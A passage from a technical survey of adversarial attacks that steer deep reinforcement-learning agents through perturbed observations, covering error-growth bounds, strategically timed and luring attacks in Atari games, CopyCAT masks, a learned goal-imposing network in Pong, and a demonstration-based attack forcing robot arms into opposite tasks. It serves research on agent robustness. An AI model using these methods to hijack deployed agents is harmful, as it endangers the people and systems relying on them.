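- L_u limits how much a difference in action can change the next state.
- L_* limits how strongly the reference controller's action changes with the state.

At each step, the existing distance contributes at most L_s δ_k to the next one. The difference between the two robots' actions contributes at most L_u times its size. That difference has two parts. In its own state, the attacked robot departs from the reference action by ε_k, and the reference action itself differs between the two states by at most L_* δ_k. Adding these up gives

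δ_{k+1} ≤ L_s δ_k + L_u(ε_k + L_* δ_k) = α δ_k + L_u ε_k, where α = L_s + L_u L_*.

Both robots start in the same state, so δ_0 = 0. The first step gives δ_1 ≤ L_u ε_0, the second gives δ_2 ≤ α L_u ε_0 + L_u ε_1, and after K decisions

δ_K ≤ L_u Σ α^(K−1−k) ε_k,

with k running from 0 to K − 1. Each mismatch is multiplied by α once for every later step. The table gives the bound for a mismatch of 0.01 at every decision and L_u = 1.

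| α | K = 10 | K = 40 | K = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 4.43 | 9,271 |

When α is below 1, the effect of old mismatches fades and the bound levels off, here at 0.1. When α is exactly 1, the bound grows in proportion to K, the number of decisions, and when α is above 1, it grows exponentially. Each decision may cover several actions. One controller that Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested carries out five actions per decision, so 120 decisions would be 600 actions.

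The bound becomes a guarantee of control if the reference robot ends well inside the target region. Suppose every state within 0.15 of its final state also counts as reaching the target. With the numbers above, the attack is then certain to succeed over any horizon if α = 0.9. If α = 1, the guarantee lasts for 15 decisions, and if α = 1.1, for only 9. (To prove that the robot also fails its original task, one needs a similar margin between the reference robot's final state and the original goal.)

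Beyond those horizons, the attacker may still be in control, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The bound is an upper limit on the distance, and the true distance can be far smaller. For example, a bound of 9,271 metres is far larger than any position error possible for a robot arm bolted to a table.

The bound can be so loose partly because it treats the reference controller's corrections as a source of error. Suppose a cart's next position is its current position plus the chosen move, so that L_s = L_u = 1, and the reference controller always moves the cart halfway back to zero, so that L_* = 0.5 and α = 1.5. With a mismatch of 0.01 at each step, the bound after 40 steps is about 221,000. But the controller halves any existing deviation at every step, so the total never exceeds 0.02. If a fixed script replaces the controller, then L_* = 0 and α = 1. The bound falls to 0.4, and the deviation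 can actually reach that value. The bound is therefore far lower for the script, even though the script's maximum deviation is 20 times the controller's.

Still, exponential growth occurs in trained agents. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares simulated runs that start 10⁻⁴ units apart. In the harder tasks, which involved a walking robot and a running "cheetah", the paths separated exponentially for agents trained with every deep reinforcement-learning method tested. If such an agent were the reference controller, α would have to be above 1. In some other environments, the paths came back together after a small disturbance.

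In the chaotic cases, the paths kept circulating within a region of high reward. The agent's exact posture became unpredictable, but it still performed its task well. The choice of target therefore matters to an attacker, who may be unable to bring a walking robot to an exact set of joint angles after 500 steps but may still be able to make it run backwards for all 500.

The instruction attack also has features of both open-loop and closed-loop steering. The attacker does nothing after the episode begins, but the robot keeps observing the scene and adjusting its movements. If the altered instruction makes the robot pursue the wrong goal, the robot corrects its own errors along the way, whereas an attacker who forces individual actions has to make those corrections. This may help explain why Puthumanaillam and colleagues could redirect whole tasks.

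### Compounding error in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's actions, and researchers in the field have long studied how small copying errors add up. In a behaviour-targeted attack, the attacker's chosen policy corresponds to the expert, and the victim under attack corresponds to the imperfect copy.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, so doubling the horizon can quadruple the excess cost. It can grow this quickly because the first mistake may lead to states the expert never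 visits, where the copy's error rate is unknown.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple worst case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and if the copy fails at every step from then on, it loses T − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.05, as in the script above, the expected loss is 2.4 steps out of 10, 23 out of 40 and 101 out of 120. The theorem's formula, T²ε, gives 5, 80 and 720. The last two exceed the total number of steps, so the theorem gives no useful limit at this error rate over longer horizons.

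Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the *copy* visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small however long the episode lasts, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound grows quadratically again.

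The endless line fits this result exactly. A step in the wrong direction leaves the victim two cells further from the target than a correct step would, so it adds two steps to the trip. With p = 0.6, the average trip takes 50 steps, 20 of them in the wrong direction. Those mistakes add 40 steps to the 10 that a perfect trip would take.

The theorem also shows that an attack's action match rate should be measured along the path the victim actually takes. A high rate along the path that the attacker's policy would take may be a poor guide to the rate on the victim's path. Ross and colleagues address the corresponding problem in training with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). They let the copy act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, add those answers to the training data and repeat. Puthumanaillam and colleagues search for altered instructions in a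 similar way. They run each promising candidate, record what the robot sees, and compare its actions on those observations with the ones it would take if told outright to do the attacker's task.

Results on whether quadratic growth is avoidable are largely compatible because they rest on different assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no learning algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions, even if the learner interacts with the environment and the expert is deterministic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same policy at every step, a suitable training loss makes the error grow only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward available also stays fixed as episodes get longer, the error need not grow at all. In their experiments on the Walker2d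 robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert, adjusted for the length of the task, stayed flat or fell slightly as the horizon grew.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) are much more pessimistic in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They construct control systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, and prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy of an expert can still grow exponentially with the horizon. On one such system, applying no control at all eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned controllers, since feedback helps only if it pushes in the right direction. But this is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues found no such growth in their experiments on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

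The results on learning apply only partly to attacks. They describe how much a learner can achieve with a limited number of demonstrations, but an observation attacker's mismatch comes partly from actions it can't force within its budget, and more demonstrations won't fix that. The exponential result also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, whereas many attackers train in a simulator, so it is most relevant to attacks that work only from recorded demonstrations. The two bounds in Ross and colleagues' paper apply more directly because they hold for any imperfect copy, regardless of why it is imperfect.

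### Sensitivity and the weight of early steps

A defender usually doesn't know which policy the attacker wants the victim to copy. Theorem 6.1 of Yamabe and colleagues therefore bounds the attacker's gain using only how much the attack changes the victim's responses.

At each step t, let κ_t be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's normal action probabilities and its probabilities under attack, averaged over the states that the *unattacked* victim visits at that step. It is zero if the attack changes nothing. Let ΔJ be the attacker's expected reward with the attack minus its expected reward without it, and let R̄ be the most it can earn in one step. The theorem reads

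(ΔJ / (√2 R̄))² ≤ Σ γ^t κ_t / (1−γ),

with the sum running over all steps from 0 onwards. It applies to any reward the attacker might choose. The factor γ^t makes early sensitivity count for more. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 1 at step 0, 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500.

If the sensitivity has the same value κ at every step, the right-hand side adds up to κ/(1−γ)², and the gain is at most √(2κ) R̄/(1−γ). A discounted total can't exceed R̄/(1−γ), so the attacker would seem to get at most a share √(2κ) of the maximum, which is 14% for κ = 0.01. Because this share doesn't depend on the horizon, long episodes would seem to give the attacker no advantage.

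This conclusion is false. Yamabe and colleagues define the return as an ordinary discounted sum, but their proof multiplies it by 1−γ, which turns it into an average reward per step with a maximum of R̄. With the discounted sum, the theorem limits the attacker's share only to √(2κ)/(1−γ). For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 14 times the maximum, so it does not constrain the attacker.

The one-way door is a counterexample to the 14% figure. The victim never goes through by choice, and the attack sends it through with probability 0.01 at each step. The divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, at every step that the theorem counts. The attacker earns 1 point for each step that begins on the far side. It gets 8% of the maximum with γ = 0.9, 50% with γ = 0.99, and 91% with γ = 0.999. The sensitivity is the same in all three cases, and only the effective horizon changes.

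A more careful version of the argument gives a useful limit. The total divergence between the attacked and unattacked paths up to step t is at most κ_0 + … + κ_t. Averaging this over time, with weights (1−γ)γ^t, gives Σ γ^t κ_t. If the attacker's reward always lies between 0 and R̄, Pinsker's inequality, which converts divergences into differences in probability, then limits the attacker's share of the maximum to

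√(½ Σ γ^t κ_t).

For equal sensitivities this is √(κ / (2(1−γ))), or 71% for the door with γ = 0.99, compared with the true figure of 50%. The theorem's main idea therefore still holds. A victim whose responses barely change under attack limits what any attacker can gain, and early steps still carry more weight. But the limit loosens as the horizon grows. When 1/(1−γ) rises from 100 to 1,000 steps, the victim's sensitivity must fall to a tenth of its former value to keep the same limit.

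Neither version of the theorem is informative about a victim that never acts randomly, such as a standard DQN agent. If an attack changes the agent's action in a state it normally visits, the divergence in that state is infinite. The theorem is more informative about agents that assign some probability to every action.

Early steps carry more weight because the attacker's reward is discounted. A change at step t can affect every later reward, and the rewards from step t onwards have a discounted total of at most γ^t R̄/(1−γ). An attacker who cares only about where the victim ends up has no reason to discount. For that attacker, the same argument limits the change in the probability of any final outcome to √(½ Σ κ_t), with every step up to the end weighted equally.

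Even equal weights describe only the bound, and which steps matter most depends on the task. Suppose a car drives along a motorway for 500 steps and then takes one of two exits. An attacker who wants the second exit can wait until the end of the drive, where the theorem's weight is 0.007. If the road instead forks at the start and the branches never meet again, the first step determines the outcome. The tracking bound allows for both situations. Over 40 decisions, the first mismatch counts 41 times as much as the last when α = 1.1, but less than 2% as much when α = 0.9. The defence that Yamabe and colleagues base on their theorem reduces the victim's sensitivity most in the early steps, so it may offer the least protection against an attacker who can wait.

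## Video-game experiments on timed, luring and goal-imposing attacks

In 2017, Lin and colleagues introduced one of the earliest attacks designed specifically for agents, the strategically timed attack, in which the attacker waits for the right moment. They also introduced the enchanting attack, which lures the victim to a chosen state. They tested both on five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command), with victims trained by DQN and by A3C. The timed attack did as much damage as a constant attack in only a quarter of the steps. The enchanting attack worked well over short horizons, but apparently less well over longer ones. Two later groups nevertheless held agents to a chosen behaviour for entire games.

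### Choosing the moment

In Pong, the ball spends much of its time far from the victim's paddle, and a wrong move then costs nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore wanted to perturb only the observations that matter. In an episode of L steps, their attacker chooses a switch b_t for each step (1 to perturb, 0 to do nothing) and a perturbation δ_t, and tries to minimise the victim's return while perturbing at most Γ steps. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, and each perturbation also changes what the victim sees later. Lin and colleagues didn't try to solve this problem exactly. They used a rule based on how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one:

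c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions a. The attacker strikes whenever this *preference gap* reaches a threshold β, so a higher β means fewer attacks.

Suppose an agent playing Pong gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to moving up, staying put and moving down. The gap between the highest and lowest is 0.86, so an attacker with a threshold of β = 0.5 attacks. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the gap is only 0.03 and the attacker waits. In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, the attacker perturbs the observation at step 84, when the ball is about to drop from the top of the screen, and the victim misses the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the score.

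For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues first turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function. The gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If one of six actions has a Q-value 1 point above the other five, the gap is 0.22, and if it is 5 points above, the gap is 0.96. A threshold that suits one game may be useless in another.

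Lin and colleagues used a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner to compute the perturbation meant to force the victim's least preferred action. The method solves an optimisation problem for each image to find a small change that produces a chosen answer. The researchers stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under two levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

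Lin and colleagues varied β to measure the victim's score at different attack rates. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as the uniform attack, which perturbs every step. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in all or nearly all games except Pong. Because A3C usually plays Atari better than DQN, the researchers suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, but comparing two training methods is weak evidence for this.

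### How few steps are enough

Kos and Song tested a different signal in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. An A3C agent also learns a *value function*, which estimates the return it can expect from the current state. Kos and Song perturbed Pong frames only when this estimate was above 1.4, reasoning that the victim was then close to winning a point. This took about 120 perturbations per game and was very effective, while perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 and did little. Both attacks used FGSM with the same budget of 0.001, so the difference must come from the timing.

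Another of their variants computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. A perturbation made for one image evidently still works on the next nine, even though the ball and paddles have moved.

Rules for timing have since become a standard part of attacks. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) includes one in its general definition of an observation attack, as a "vulnerability indicator" that is either true or false for each observation. A high value indicates that things are going well for the victim, whatever it does next, and a large preference gap indicates that the victim is confident, but neither directly measures how much harm a wrong action would do. Qiaoben and colleagues showed with their gridworlds that good timing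 doesn't help if the available wrong action doesn't lead to a bad outcome.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), a different group from the developers of PA-AD, estimated the harm of wrong actions by predicting their later effects in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their *critical-point attack*, the attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker predicts the state the victim will reach in M steps without interference, and the state it would reach in the same M steps under each possible sequence of N forced actions. The attacker scores the difference with a danger measure written for each task. If the difference for a sequence exceeds a threshold, the attacker forces that sequence. Otherwise it waits.

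In the driving simulator TORCS, the attacker measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the track. It tried 200 steering angles for a single forced action and looked three steps ahead. It predicted the critical moments correctly 81.5% of the time. In Pong and Breakout, the danger measure combined the distance between paddle and ball with the probability that the ball was heading for the victim's side. Since a screen image doesn't give these positions directly, the model predicted the contents of the game's memory.

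Sun and colleagues also built an *antagonist attack*, which needs no hand-written danger measure. A second agent, trained on the negative of the victim's reward, learns when to strike and which action to force, up to a fixed number of strikes. The table gives the number of perturbed steps each attack needed for a similar effect.

| Attack | Pong | Breakout | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed | 6 | 5 | about 80 |
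| Antagonist | 3 | 3 | not reported |
| Critical-point | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues' Atari counts seem to be per point or per life, not per game. They report attack rates of 9.0% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout for the strategically timed attack. Its six steps in Pong are 9% of about 67 steps, which is far shorter than a game, and they describe the antagonist's three steps as three in "one life cycle". A game of Pong ends when one player has 21 points, so losing every point would take about 42 perturbed steps at two per point. Kos and Song's 120 perturbations per game similarly come to at most six per point, no more than the strategically timed attack needed in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

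The gap in TORCS arose because the two attacks struck at different points on the road. On a straight stretch, the victim strongly preferred to keep going straight because this earned the most reward. The strategically timed attack therefore struck there, although the car had room to recover. The critical-point attack mostly struck near a corner, where the car was unstable.

Other studies have reported similarly sparse attacks. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), Qu, Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the victim's inputs and action probabilities. Their attack still completely misled a DQN agent in Breakout by perturbing 1% of the frames, and changing 0.01% of the input significantly reduced the performance of all four kinds of agent they tested on that game. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker can choose not to attack at any given step,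 so it learns when to attack.

All these attacks exploit game rules under which a few steps of mistaken play lead to a lost point, a lost life or a crash. The attacker only has to control the victim for those steps, and a longer game just gives it more chances to do so.

Recent untargeted attacks have mostly returned to perturbing continuously, with the aim of doing more damage. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to generate perturbations that take earlier ones into account, over several time scales at once. Across Atari, simulated control tasks and a football game, the attack outperformed the existing reward-based attack by about 3%, so remembering earlier perturbations seems to add little. That fits the theoretical result that the worst attack on a victim without memory needs only the current state.

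The attack in *CIVA* (2026) aims at agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. Starting at step 200 of a Pong game, it cut the reward by 86%, compared with 67% for the maximal action difference attack and under 25% for the others. The victim's total then levelled off at about 3 points, so the damage lasted as long as the attack did. (The budget was large, at 24 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.)

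### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The enchanting attack has a harder job, because the victim must be in one particular state s_g exactly H steps after the attack begins. Lin and colleagues divided the task in two. They first asked which actions would take the victim there if the attacker could choose them freely, and then used perturbations to make the victim take them. The attack repeats four operations at every step:

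1. A video-prediction model takes the current images and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the image at the end of the sequence. Lin and colleagues trained it on recordings of the game, without any information about the victim.
2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences and ranks them by how close the predicted final image is to the target image. It keeps the best 400, adjusts its sampling probabilities to favour the actions in them, and samples again. After five rounds it chooses the sequence with the closest predicted result. This procedure is the *cross-entropy method*.
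3. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action of the chosen sequence, using the same method by Carlini and Wagner as the timed attack.
4. The game moves on to a new state, and the attacker discards the rest of the plan and starts again from there.

The last operation makes the attack closed-loop, but the planning takes a lot of computation. For a target 120 steps away, with five rounds of 2,000 sequences, the attacker must predict 1.2 million steps before forcing a single action. Even so, for a target 40 steps away in Pong, the planner evaluates only 10,000 of the about 10³¹ sequences that the game's six actions can form. It can succeed only because many sequences lead to nearly the same image and because each round concentrates on the promising ones.

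To test the attack, Lin and colleagues let the victim play for a while and saved the game. They played H random actions from that point and recorded the final image as the target. They then restored the saved game, ran the attack for H steps and measured the distance between the image it reached and the target. They repeated this from ten starting points, spread evenly from the beginning of an average game to nine-tenths of the way through, with the horizon H set to 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 steps.

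For horizons below 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert). Lin and colleagues attribute its worse results in Seaquest and Chopper Command to the video-prediction model, which was less accurate there because several enemies move at random. They give no numerical success rate for longer horizons, but limiting the claim to short ones implies that the rate eventually fell below 70% as the horizon grew.

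Agents usually repeat each action for several frames, so 40 steps of an Atari game last two or three seconds. The results section gives the horizon as "H < 40", which makes 20 steps the longest horizon covered, but the conclusion gives it as "in 40 steps".

### What counted as success

Lin and colleagues drew their targets at random to avoid choosing convenient ones. Random play also guarantees that some sequence of actions leads to the target, at least if the game's own random events repeat. But the resulting targets are easy to reach, because random moves largely cancel out. Kos and Song note that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, namely moving up, moving down and doing nothing. If each effect is equally likely and each move shifts the paddle by one unit, the paddle is typically about 5 units from its starting point after 40 random actions, compared with 40 units if every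 move were in the same direction. After 120 random actions, the typical distance is still only 9 units. An attacker with a 40-step horizon therefore has plenty of time to cover either distance. Driving a car to an address across town in the same number of steps would be much harder.

The definition of closeness is also a problem. Lin and colleagues divided the Euclidean distance between the two images by a constant "given by the image resolution" and counted any result up to 1 as a success, so the strictness of the test depends on the constant. For an image of 84 × 84, or 7,056, pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, a constant of 84 would fail a trial over a single pixel that is wrong by 85 levels, whereas a constant of 7,056 would let two images differ completely in a tenth of their pixels and still count as the same state. Almost any two frames of Pong would then pass, because the ball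 and the paddles cover far less than a tenth of the screen.

Even a strict pixel distance is a poor measure of what matters in a game. Images of a ball just in front of the paddle and just behind it are nearly identical, but the point is lost once the ball is behind the paddle. A flashing background could also create a large pixel distance between two equivalent situations.

These doubts would matter less if the paper reported a success rate for the unattacked victim or for random noise, but it reports neither. A competent player and a random one may well produce similar images after 5 or 10 steps, since they start from the same position and most of the screen doesn't depend on the player. Lin and colleagues also don't give the number of trials per starting point. If they ran one trial from each, every success rate would come from ten trials, and seven successes in ten are compatible with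 a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

The experiment therefore showed that planned luring is possible, but not how much control it gives. Sun and colleagues criticise the attack for a low success rate over long ranges, where accurate prediction is hard, although they didn't test the attack. In their own work, they similarly found that reward predictions became inaccurate as they looked more steps ahead, which is one reason they switched to a hand-written danger measure and a horizon of two or three steps.

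### Copying another player for a whole game

Hussenot and colleagues did not use planning. In their "helpful" attacks, which made a DQN agent copy Rainbow, the attacker already has Rainbow's complete policy and only has to look up its action in the current state. Games could last up to 27,000 steps, and the best scores came when the agent's actions matched Rainbow's more than 95% of the time.

Controlling an agent this way took larger perturbations than damaging its score. On Space Invaders, perturbations of up to 0.1 brightness levels out of 255 halved Rainbow's score, and 0.2 levels reduced it to that of random play. Steering DQN towards Rainbow's actions took about 1.5 levels. These figures are for different agents, but 0.2 levels was generally enough to ruin DQN's score too, so steering DQN took roughly seven times the perturbation needed to ruin its score. On Air Raid, steering took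 only 0.5 levels, or about 2.5 times as much. Even 1.5 levels is less than Lin and colleagues allowed, and far too faint for a player to notice.

Computing a new perturbation at every step may be too slow for an attack on a running system. Kos and Song's reused perturbations had already suggested that this might be unnecessary. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, prepared one fixed mask for each action in advance, such as a "move left" mask and a "fire" mask. Adding the mask to whatever is on the screen should make the victim take that action. To make the mask δ_a for action a, they recorded 10,000 observations of the victim at play and searched for the mask that maximises the average of

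log π(a | o + δ_a)

over those observations o, with a limit on the change to any pixel and a penalty for larger masks. (The victim also receives its earlier frames, which the formula leaves out.) During the game, the attacker only has to look up Rainbow's action and add the matching mask.

CopyCAT made the victim take more than 99% of the chosen actions and brought its score up to Rainbow's on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. This required a perturbation limit of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 10 brightness levels, which is several times what the individually computed perturbations needed, because each mask has to work on every image. In these games, then, the same few masks could force nearly every action in nearly every state the victim reached.

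The experiments also show that a fairly high action match rate can be misleading. With one setting of the masks, the victim took the chosen action 85% of the time, but its score never reached Rainbow's. FGSM peaked at about 75% on Space Invaders and did not reproduce Rainbow's behaviour on any of the three games. If misses come at random, a 99% match rate means one miss every 100 steps on average, while an 85% rate means one every 7, which is often enough that a Space Invaders player will soon move into a shot.

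Hussenot and colleagues used the score as their evidence that the victim behaved like Rainbow. This evidence is indirect, because two players can reach the same score in different ways. But perturbations normally make an agent play worse, so it seems unlikely that a victim would play much better than usual by accident. The score is therefore more convincing here than it would be for an attack meant to do harm.

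Hussenot and colleagues also attacked DQN networks with random weights, because trained DQN and Rainbow agents have learned the same task and might agree on many moves without an attack. Both CopyCAT and FGSM could make these untrained networks follow Rainbow, and FGSM did so at least as well as CopyCAT. Training seems to make an agent harder to control, since FGSM failed on the trained victims.

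CopyCAT was also tested without access to the victim's weights. The attacker trained masks on four other DQN agents, 100 for each action, and then queried the victim to find the mask that worked best. This was effective on Air Raid, but less so than the white-box attack.

Tests of targeted attacks still often measure success only one action at a time. *SEBA* (2025), which covers agents with continuous actions, counts a step as a success if one component of the victim's action falls within a chosen interval. By this measure, SEBA succeeded far more often than PGD. But the component would sometimes fall within the interval without an attack, and more often the wider the interval. The CopyCAT results also show that an attacker can succeed at 85% of steps and still not get the behaviour it wanted.

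### Imposing a new goal

An attacker may want a behaviour for which no ready-made policy exists. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) specified the desired behaviour only through a reward. They placed a second network in front of a trained DQN agent. This network computes a perturbation from the game images and adds it to them before they reach the victim. They trained the two networks as one large DQN agent on the attacker's reward, updating only the added network's weights. Training requires white-box access, but afterwards each perturbation takes a single forward pass.

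Tretschk and colleagues used Pong and gave the attacker 1 point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. This goal conflicts with winning, which requires putting the ball where the opponent isn't. Agents they trained from scratch to hit the centre did badly at the normal game.

They attacked eight victims, three published by OpenAI and five they had trained themselves, for 40,000 frames from each of five random starts. Without an attack, the victims hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames, because some winning shots go there. Under attack, they hit it far more often, matching the agents trained for that purpose. The attacker's total kept rising until the end of the run. This experiment therefore includes the unattacked baseline that Lin and colleagues omitted and an upper reference point, the score of an agent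 trained to pursue the attacker's goal.

The budget allowed an average change of about 4 brightness levels per pixel. These perturbations were visible, though Tretschk and colleagues judged that they wouldn't bother a human player. Unlike Hussenot and colleagues, they perturbed all four frames in the victim's input, which makes the attack easier. Larger budgets didn't reliably improve the attack, apparently because training became unstable.

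For comparison, they also built an attack from separate parts. One of the agents trained to hit the centre chose the action at each step, and FGSM tried to force it. The results depended heavily on the victim:

| Victims | Actions that FGSM forced | Centre hits under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained by Tretschk and colleagues | 86–95% | About as many as with the learned network |
| Three published by OpenAI | 49–61% | Far fewer |

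All eight victims used the same architecture and played the same game. The OpenAI agents had trained for 200 million frames, compared with 80 million for the others, and had taken fewer random actions late in training. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that this made them more resistant to FGSM. The learned attack network controlled both groups, perhaps because it had trained with each victim and could find perturbations that worked on that victim. It also had ten times the perturbation budget, but a larger budget would not have helped FGSM, since Tretschk and colleagues had already chosen the perturbation size at which FGSM forced the most actions.

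The match rate an attacker needs depends on the task as well as the attack. A rate of 86–95% was enough here, while 85% fell short in the CopyCAT experiments, because wrong actions matter less in Pong. Half of the game's six actions duplicate the effects of others, so a victim that takes the "wrong" action may still move the paddle correctly. The attacker also has time to correct a wrong move while the ball travels to the opponent and back.

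### Why control faded in one experiment and lasted in the others

All three groups let the attacker respond to the state the victim had reached, so the difference between open-loop and closed-loop steering can't explain their results. They differed in how the attacker chose its response. In a 120-step enchanting attack, the first forced action depends on a prediction of the screen 120 steps later. Small errors in each predicted frame feed into the next, and a random enemy can invalidate the prediction altogether. The predictions improve as the target gets closer, but by then the victim may be unable to reach it in time.

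The attackers built by Hussenot and colleagues and by Tretschk and colleagues relied on earlier training and made no predictions during the game. Rainbow, used by Hussenot and colleagues, had learned from millions of frames of real play which action tends to work well in each situation, and the network that Tretschk and colleagues put in front of their Pong agents had learned which perturbation tends to work well. Such an attacker only has to recognise the current situation, which is no harder at step 10,000 than at step 10. It can also cope with chance events, such as the "sticky actions" in Hussenot and colleagues' games, where the game sometimes ignores the player's latest action and repeats the previous one. This would disrupt a long planned sequence of actions, but Rainbow chooses its next action from the new position.

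The goals also differed. The enchanting attacker must bring the victim to one target image at a set time, so the attack fails if the victim arrives three steps early and moves on. The Pong attacker can miss a shot and try again with the next one. If it succeeds with 60% of its shots, it scores about 6 points from 10 shots and 600 from 1,000, and its total rises in a straight line however long the game lasts. A steadily rising total therefore shows that the attacker's control isn't fading, though that control may be incomplete.

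Pong also keeps the attacker's mistakes from accumulating, because every serve puts the ball back in play from the middle. The unattacked victims won more than 100 points in 40,000 frames, so a new serve came at least every 400 frames on average. If these are the game's own frames, and the victim repeats each action for four of them, that is about 100 decisions, so the average rally is no longer than Lin and colleagues' longest horizon. In the tracking bound, the distance δ between the actual and the intended path therefore returns almost to zero before it can grow.

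Restarts can't be the whole explanation, because CopyCAT also kept control in HERO, a platform game in which the player moves through changing surroundings. But its match rate there was above 99%, and its target policy was good at recovering from trouble. Neither group tried to bring the agent to an exact state at a fixed time, so their results don't show whether a learned attacker could reach a single distant target.

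Lin and colleagues could have tested how much of the drop in success came from poor predictions. They could already save and restore the game, so they could have run the planner's action sequences in the game itself instead of the video model. If success had then stayed high at 120 steps, prediction would have been the main obstacle; otherwise, the cause would have been the search or actions that the attacker couldn't force.

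## Simulated robots pushed into the opposite task

A robot arm is a stricter test of an attacker's control than a Pong player. To make an arm that has learned to open a window close it instead, the attacker must get it to bring a particular object to a particular place, which its training never rewarded. Yamabe and colleagues ran this test in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used five pairs of opposite tasks: opening and closing a window, a drawer, and a faucet; pressing and pulling a handle from the side; and locking and unlocking a door. In each attack, the victim had learned one task of a pair and the attacker wanted it to do the other. Testing both directions gave ten attacks.

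Minimising the victim's return would not make it perform the opposite task. Each Meta-World task has its own reward function, and the reward for closing a window isn't the negative of the reward for opening one. An arm that never touches the window gets little reward for opening it, but doesn't close it either.

The arm's observation has 39 numbers and its action has four. Yamabe and colleagues standardised the observations, so a budget of ε = 0.3 let the attacker shift each number by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If a reading is normally distributed, that shift can move it from the median to about the 62nd percentile.

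### Learning an attack from demonstrations

An attacker with a reward function for the opposite task can give it to SA-RL or PA-AD in place of the victim's negated reward. But writing a reward function for a robot takes skill, while demonstrating the behaviour a few times is often easy. The *Behavior Imitation Attack* (BIA), which Yamabe and colleagues introduced, therefore works from demonstrations. The attacker trains one network to choose the perturbations and another, the *discriminator*, to tell the attacked victim's behaviour from the demonstrations. Training repeats three steps:

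1. The victim acts while the attacker's network perturbs its observations, and the attacker records the true states and the victim's actions.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and on the demonstrations. Its output D(s,a) estimates the probability that action a in state s came from the attacked victim.
3. The attacker's network receives a reward of −log D(s,a) for each recorded step and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning.

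The attacker's reward is only 0.11 when the discriminator assigns a 90% probability to a step having come from the attacked victim, but 2.30 when it assigns 10% because the step looks like a demonstration. The discriminator keeps training, so the attacker has to remove increasingly subtle differences between the victim's behavior and the demonstrations. If the attacker removes them all, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every step.

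This is a standard imitation-learning method, except that the policy that acts is the victim's and stays fixed, so the learner adjusts only what the victim sees instead of the policy itself. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of difference measures, maximising the discriminator-based reward is equivalent to minimising the difference between the attacked victim's policy π∘ν and the target policy. As with SA-RL, the attacker never needs a gradient through the victim's network.

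In the no-box version, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states and ignores the actions. The attacker needs more access than the name suggests, because the victim must still take part in the training. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* counts this as querying the victim. That paper's own attack trains a stand-in policy instead, but it is designed to cause safety violations and can't specify a task. A BIA attacker needs the real victim, or a working copy, for about six hours of training on an H100 processor.

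### Results on undefended victims

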